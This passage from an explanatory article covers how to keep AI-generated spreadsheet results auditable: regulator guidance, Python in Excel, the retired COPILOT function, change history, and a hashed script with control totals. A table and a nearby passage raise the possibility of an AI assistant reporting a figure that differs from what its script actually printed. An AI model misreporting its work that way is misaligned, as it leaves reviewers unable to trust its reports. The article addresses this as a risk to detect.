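| A script with its input file and log | Read each step, rerun the script on the same file, compare the output with the log, and try altered data | Proof that the input file matches the company's sales system and that nobody edited the log |

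An auditor can still check the pasted value if the company also supplies the sales table. Recalculating the 500 takes a minute and gives good evidence for the arithmetic, but that evidence comes from the auditor's own work, and the summary adds little to it. If recalculating would take too long, the auditor would probably ask the company to reconstruct the calculation. If the company failed to do so and no other test was practical, the auditor could not rely on the number.

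Live formulas are convenient when the workbook contains the complete original table. If the company first merged twelve monthly files and dropped some rows, it is better to deliver the script, as long as someone on the audit team can read it.

Even with the script, the auditor can trace a result only as far back as the input file. The auditor needs an invoice or a bank record to check whether Diaz paid 500 or 800 on the last row, and some other record of the company's sales to check whether the file is missing a seventh row.

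### What regulators and professional bodies advise on AI

The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), gives more detailed guidance. It covers tools that auditors use themselves, but much of it would also suit a company's analysts. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) suggests that an audit file record the tool and model versions, any settings the team changed, the data or prompts the team entered, how the team made sure the data was complete and accurate, and how it used the output. If a product has no visible version number, the firm should document how it makes sure the tool remains suitable.

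None of this is mandatory. The FRC accepts less detailed records if auditors check every output against its source, and it warns that too much documentation takes time away from the audit. It also lets teams that run a tool several times choose whether to document every run or only the last. That seems too lenient for tools that can give different answers to the same question, and the PCAOB's rule on contradictory information gives teams less discretion.

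One of the FRC's hypothetical examples shows why a flag is more useful when it comes with a reason. A tool flags some accounting entries because their amounts are unusual for entries with that description at that time of day. The auditors find that the amounts are right, so they check similar entries that the tool did not flag. Those entries record genuine transactions but have the wrong description. The auditors would have had no cause to check them without knowing the reason for the flag.

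The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) followed in March. ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026) called it the first such guidance from any audit regulator, but advised auditors to start with the worked examples because the document takes time to digest. The FRC says that having a model write code for a computational tool is significantly less risky than having it attempt the computation itself. It didn't compare code with spreadsheet formulas, so its advice doesn't favour either side in the dispute over where an assistant should work.

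How much checking the FRC expects depends on what the auditor does with the output. In one example, a tool summarises board minutes, and the auditor still reads the minutes to check that the summary is complete and accurate. In another, a tool scores contracts for risk, and the auditor tests the ones with high scores. Nobody reviews each score, because the evidence about revenue comes from testing the contracts. The tool could still give a risky contract a low score, so the firm tests it on many kinds of contract beforehand and tells its auditors to watch for signs that the scoring has gone wrong.

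The FRC also suggests that a tool's output could include the "chain of thought" behind it, to help auditors interpret the output correctly. It may help with that, but like a model's other explanations, the chain of thought is not a record of the computation.

*AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) describes advice from the American Institute of CPAs, a professional body for accountants in the United States. The institute tells auditors to determine early on how far a company relies on AI in its financial reporting, and lists invented output and poor explainability among the risks. Auditors remain responsible for their conclusions when they use AI themselves. The institute plans to add more detailed guidance on evaluating evidence when a company uses AI. Until it does, an auditor who receives the 500 has to work mainly from the general rules.

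*AI standard setting regulation in audit part 1*, from California's accounting society, CalCPA, applies those rules and concludes that an AI-generated exception report or a dashboard showing green is not sufficient appropriate evidence on its own. The workbooks in which a summary cell read "OK" above broken checks support that position.

### Whether any law requires a log

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, but that duty doesn't cover ordinary spreadsheet analysis, such as calculating revenue per paying customer. High-risk stand-alone systems include those for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Classification depends more on how a system is used than on its software, so a company that set up a similar assistant to rank job applicants could come under the high-risk rules.

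Those rules are not yet in force. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the whole Act is expected to apply.

Other laws may require a business to keep the records behind its accounts, whether a person or an AI assistant prepared them. But an event log kept to comply with a law might not provide the evidence AS 1105 calls for, because it could omit the code and the data.

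## Ways to keep the computation with the result

A company avoids that gap if the code and the data stay with the result from the start. Several arrangements between a pasted value and an ordinary formula do this, at least in part:

| Arrangement | Where it runs | Where the instructions are | When it recalculates | Same answer twice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted value | Anywhere | Not in the workbook | Never | Nothing to rerun |
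| Pasted value with a saved script | Usually a separate environment | In a file or on a notes sheet | When someone reruns the script | Yes, with the same data, library versions and random seed |
| Power Query, Excel's tool for importing and cleaning data | Excel's query engine | In the workbook, as a list of steps | When someone refreshes the query | Yes, if the source hasn't changed |
| Python in Excel | Microsoft's cloud | In the cell | When its inputs change | Yes, with the same library versions and random seed |
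| COPILOT function (retired) | A language model in Microsoft's cloud | The request is in the cell, but the method isn't | When its inputs change | Not necessarily |
| Ordinary formula | Excel | In the cell | When its inputs change | Yes, apart from functions such as `RAND` |

### Python in a cell

Python in Excel lets a user type a program into a cell as if it were a formula. The program for the sales question is nearly the same as the one the chat assistant wrote:

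```python
df = xl("A1:C7", headers=True)
paid = df[df["Account type"] == "paid"]
paid["Amount"].sum() / paid["Customer"].nunique()
```

The `xl()` function reads the sales table, and the cell displays the value of the last line, 500. Microsoft's *Data security and Python in Excel* explains that the code runs in an isolated container in the company's cloud. The code can read only the data it refers to and return only values or images. Microsoft destroys the container after use and keeps none of the data.

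The calculation runs in a separate, temporary environment, but anyone who opens the workbook can read the code. If someone corrects C6 to 800, Excel reruns the code and the result changes to 600. The objection to fixed results calculated elsewhere therefore doesn't apply.

Python in Excel also provides much of what is needed to rerun an analysis. The workbook contains the code and usually the data. The code runs in a container without network access, so it can't install a different package partway through. An existing workbook keeps using the versions of Python and its libraries that were current when its author created it, and Excel prompts users to upgrade when a newer set is available. Users who upgrade should compare the results before and after.

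The 10,000-trial simulation suits this arrangement because its few lines of code fit in one cell. The growth rate can go in a labelled cell that the code reads with `xl()`, so a manager who can't program can change it.

A Python cell in Excel can't return formulas, so a table cleaned with Python contains only plain values, and a reviewer has to go to the cell with the code to see where they came from. A reviewer can read the code but not test it while a workbook from the internet is in Protected View, Excel's restricted mode for untrusted files. The same is true if an organisation has blocked Python, in which case the cells show `#BLOCKED!`.

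### What Copilot leaves in the workbook

Copilot's App Skills feature in Excel used to create a new worksheet for an analysis and insert the Python code there, for people who couldn't write it themselves, according to Microsoft's *Get advanced data analysis using Copilot in Excel App Skills*. Microsoft removed App Skills by the end of February 2026. It acknowledged in *App Skills is evolving with Copilot in Excel* (2026) that neither Copilot Chat nor the editing agent could yet do this kind of analysis with Python in Excel.

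Python came back in April as part of Edit with Copilot. Microsoft said Copilot could use it to transform data, draw charts and carry out multi-step tasks, at the user's request or automatically when appropriate. Microsoft did not specify in the announcement whether the code would stay in the workbook.

Microsoft's other descriptions don't settle whether Copilot leaves its code in the workbook or only the results. Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel* says Copilot uses Excel's built-in features and that content "stays editable", but a pasted value is editable too. Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* mentions only that code runs through Copilot's existing tools in "approved environments". Collab365 Spaces' *Excel Copilot runs Python analysis inside existing workbooks*, a summary of the August release notes, reports that Copilot writes the results back into the workbook, which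 could mean values alone. A user who needs the code should ask for it and then select the cell to check whether it contains code or only a value.

In August 2026, Microsoft introduced a Python skill for Insiders, the customers who test features early. The skill is a packaged set of instructions that Copilot uses to create "editable, refreshable Python formulas" (*What is New in Excel for August 2026*, 2026). This restores what App Skills did, but perhaps not for everyone, because Microsoft's December 2026 list of Copilot's built-in skills has no Python skill, although it includes several skills that are still rolling out.

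For cleaning data, people who don't program may get more use from a Copilot skill that Microsoft added to the web version of Excel in October. According to Releasebot's copy of the announcement, Copilot can fetch and prepare data with Power Query and leave a query that the user can inspect, edit and refresh. If Copilot removes trial accounts this way, the filter remains as a step in the query. A reviewer who finds only five rows in the sheet can open the query and see why.

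### The COPILOT function

Excel's COPILOT function put a language model inside a formula. A user could write:

`=COPILOT("What is the revenue per paying customer?", A1:C7)`

The request in this formula doesn't determine a calculation. The model might include Baker or leave him out, and a reader couldn't tell which from the cell. The formula is still live by the usual tests, since it refers to the sales table, recalculates when the table changes, and contains a request that a colleague can read.

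The answer could also change while the data stayed the same. Microsoft's *COPILOT Function* warned that results might differ over time "even with the same arguments", partly because Microsoft would replace the model, which was then GPT-4.1 mini. An earlier version of the page called the function "non-deterministic". After an update in May 2026, the function could also search the web, so an answer might depend on pages that the formula did not list.

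Microsoft advised against using the function for any numerical calculation, and recommended ordinary formulas wherever accuracy or reproducibility mattered. It also told users not to use the function to look up data in the workbook, or for work with legal, regulatory or compliance implications, including financial reporting. It recommended the function for jobs that ordinary formulas can't do, such as summarising text or sorting comments into categories.

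Small variations add up quickly when a model sorts comments. Suppose each of 100 complaints has a 98 percent chance of getting the same category on a second run, independently of the others. The chance that the whole column stays the same is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. A count of complaints about delivery would then often change when someone reopens the workbook.

To stop this, Microsoft suggested pasting the results as values. That is sensible here, because a reader can compare each fixed category with the complaint next to it, and an ordinary formula can count the categories. Pasting removes the formula that contained the request, so the user should save the request, the model and the date beside the results.

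The function never left preview. Microsoft's *Frontier =COPILOT function in Excel will no longer be available* (2026) set its retirement for 14 September 2026 and directed users to Copilot's side pane. TechRadar's *Microsoft is dropping its Excel Copilot function after only a year* (2026) reported that Microsoft had planned to launch it in January 2027.

Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* (2026) objected that a side pane is no substitute for the function, because a formula stays visible in the workbook, while a chat answer has to be pasted in by hand. The objection is fair in that the formula preserves the request, but neither a formula nor a chat answer records how the model arrived at its result. The same problem remains with add-ins such as GPT for Excel, which still offers a function of this type, and Google has been testing one for Sheets.

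### What change records and citations prove

Copilot's highlights on altered cells disappear once the user is done, so a later reviewer has to rely on Excel's change history. Microsoft's *Show changes made in a workbook* describes a list of who changed which cell and when, with the previous value, going back 365 days. Office Watch noted that the list gives the old and new formula if the cell contained one. An entry for F4 might therefore show that Copilot entered `=F2/F3` on 3 December, which records the calculation. If Copilot instead ran Python somewhere else and then entered 500, the entry shows only when the number was entered.

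The change history is better evidence about inputs. Suppose a colleague changed B4 from "paid" to "trial" last week. The formulas and the Python program use the new label and contain no trace of the old one, but the change history records the old label, the colleague's name and the date.

A user can also ask Copilot to summarise the history. Microsoft's *Review the change history of your workbook with Copilot in Excel* warns that some edits may be missing if they were made in an unsupported version of Excel or with an untracked feature. A model writes the summary, so for anything important a reviewer should open the list of changes itself. Auditors must keep their files for seven years, much longer than the 365 days of history, so a company would need saved versions of the workbook for older changes.

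When Claude for Excel or Copilot gives a figure with a link to a cell, the reader can confirm that the cell contains that figure, but this doesn't establish that it is the right cell. For example, if an assistant gave revenue per paying customer as 500 and cited C6, the reader would find 500 there, but that number is one of Diaz's payments.

A log that the assistant writes is evidence only of what it reported doing, and chat histories can be lost. Anthropic says some Windows users of Claude for Excel lost theirs after Microsoft's updates in September and October 2026. Audit logs for Anthropic's Enterprise customers don't include activity in the add-in, but these customers can get the sessions through a separate compliance interface.

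Copilot also has a skill that looks for "hardcoded overrides" in financial models. It might find the 500 pasted into G4, but that wouldn't recover the calculation that produced the number.

### An audit record for the 500

Someone who has to paste a result can keep a small record with it. For the sales question, the user first saves an untouched copy of `sales.xlsx`, then asks the assistant to run a script that prints its own evidence:

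```python
import hashlib, platform
import openpyxl
import pandas as pd

path = "sales.xlsx"
with open(path, "rb") as f:
    print("SHA-256", hashlib.sha256(f.read()).hexdigest())
print("Python", platform.python_version())
print("pandas", pd.__version__, "openpyxl", openpyxl.__version__)

df = pd.read_excel(path)
is_paid = df["Account type"] == "paid"
used, excluded = df[is_paid], df[~is_paid]

for name, rows in [("read", df), ("excluded", excluded), ("used", used)]:
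    print(name, len(rows), "rows, amount", rows["Amount"].sum())
print(excluded)

# Expected figures come from the sales system, not from this file
assert len(df) == 6 and df["Amount"].sum() == 2000
print("Result", used["Amount"].sum() / used["Customer"].nunique())
```

The first output is a hash, a 64-character code that the program calculates from the file's contents. If anyone changes one payment in the saved copy, the hash will be completely different. Excel also changes some of the file's contents whenever it saves, so a different hash proves that the file has changed but not that the sales figures have. The copy should therefore be read-only.

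The counts and amounts are control totals, which accountants use to make sure that no records have gone missing or appeared from nowhere. The complete record looks like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Revenue per paying customer, where "paying" means "paid" in column B |
| Input | The saved copy of `sales.xlsx` and its hash |
| Method | The script |
| Software | The versions of Python, pandas and openpyxl, the library that reads the Excel file |
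| Rows | 6 read, 1 excluded (Baker, trial), 5 used |
| Amounts | 2,000 in total, 500 excluded, 1,500 used |
| Output | 500, with the full printed log |
| Independent check | A live formula in the workbook, which also gives 500 |

The definition comes first for the same reason that an execution contract precedes the code: a reviewer needs something to compare the method with.

For the last item, the user pastes the script's 500 into G4 of the working file and enters the single-cell formula from earlier in F4. A third cell compares them:

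`=IF(ABS(F4-G4)<0.005,"OK","CHECK")`

If someone later corrects C6 to 800, F4 changes to 600 and the third cell changes to "CHECK". G4 is still a pasted value, but it can no longer go out of date unnoticed. The formula is independent only if its author works from the definition. An assistant that translates its own Python into Excel will probably copy its mistakes too.

### Which errors the record catches

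No single item is enough, and the control totals and the formula catch quite different mistakes:

| Error | Exposed by | Missed by |
|---|---|---|
| The script includes Baker and gets 2,000 / 4 = 500 by luck | Control totals: no rows excluded, 2,000 used | The formula, which also gives 500 |
| The script divides by payments and gets 300 | The formula | Control totals, which are all correct |
| The script leaves out Diaz's 500 instead of Baker's | The formula, because the script gives 1,500 / 4 = 375; also the printed row | The row counts and amounts, which don't change |
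| The assistant reports 550 when the script printed 500 | The saved output | The hash |
| Someone alters the saved input later | The hash | The formula, which uses the working file |
| A new version of pandas reads the file differently | A rerun, with the version list to help find the cause | The original output |

The control totals have to come from the same tables as the result. Suppose the script printed all the totals above but its last line used `df` instead of `used`. The log would correctly list five rows and 1,500, the answer would be 500, and the formula would match. Only someone who read the last line or tested the script by changing Baker's amount to 9,999 would discover that the calculation included Baker.

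Comparing the script's count and total with the six sales and 2,000 recorded in the company's sales system would reveal a row that went missing before the script read the file. Checking that the used and excluded amounts add up to the total would not reveal this, because the script puts every row into one table or the other, so the amounts always add up.

Together, these items do not catch every error. If Chen paid 600 but the file and the sales system both have 300, the correct answer is 600, although the whole record supports 500. If the company counts customers as paying only once their refund period is over, the script and the formula will both use the wrong definition. Someone who wants to deceive a reviewer can also change the input, rerun the script and replace the hash. Sending the hash to a colleague on the day of the analysis makes this harder.

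### What the record costs

An assistant can write the extra lines of the script in seconds. The user's time goes on saving the file, getting two figures from the sales system and entering a formula. Suppose this takes 15 minutes and costs $20, one analysis in ten is wrong, and the record exposes 80 percent of errors. It pays for itself if an error would cost more than

$20 / (0.1 × 0.8) = $250

Keeping a record of the computation is too much trouble for a casual question, but worthwhile for a number in a board report. For a monthly report, it takes less work after the first time because the script and the formula need few changes.

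The record also contains more private information than the result. The input file lists who the customers are and what they paid, and the log includes Baker's name, none of which appears in the result, 500. A user can keep the input in a restricted folder and share only the hash, but people without access to the folder then can't rerun the script. Similarly, someone who deletes a salary from a cell before sharing a workbook may leave it visible in the change history as the previous value.

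Deleting conversations protects customers' data but may destroy the only copy of the code. Anthropic deletes Claude for Excel's inputs and outputs from its servers within 30 days, with some exceptions, and clearing the chat history removes only the copy on the user's computer. Custom retention periods that an organisation has set for its other Claude products don't apply to the add-in. In Copilot, users can't yet delete individual conversations. Saving the script and its output separately is therefore safer than relying on the chat.

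Users can reduce the exposure by removing columns that the analysis doesn't need and replacing customers' names with codes before uploading the file. The script would still count three paying customers. But somebody has to keep the list that matches codes to names, or an auditor can't find the invoices behind the payments.
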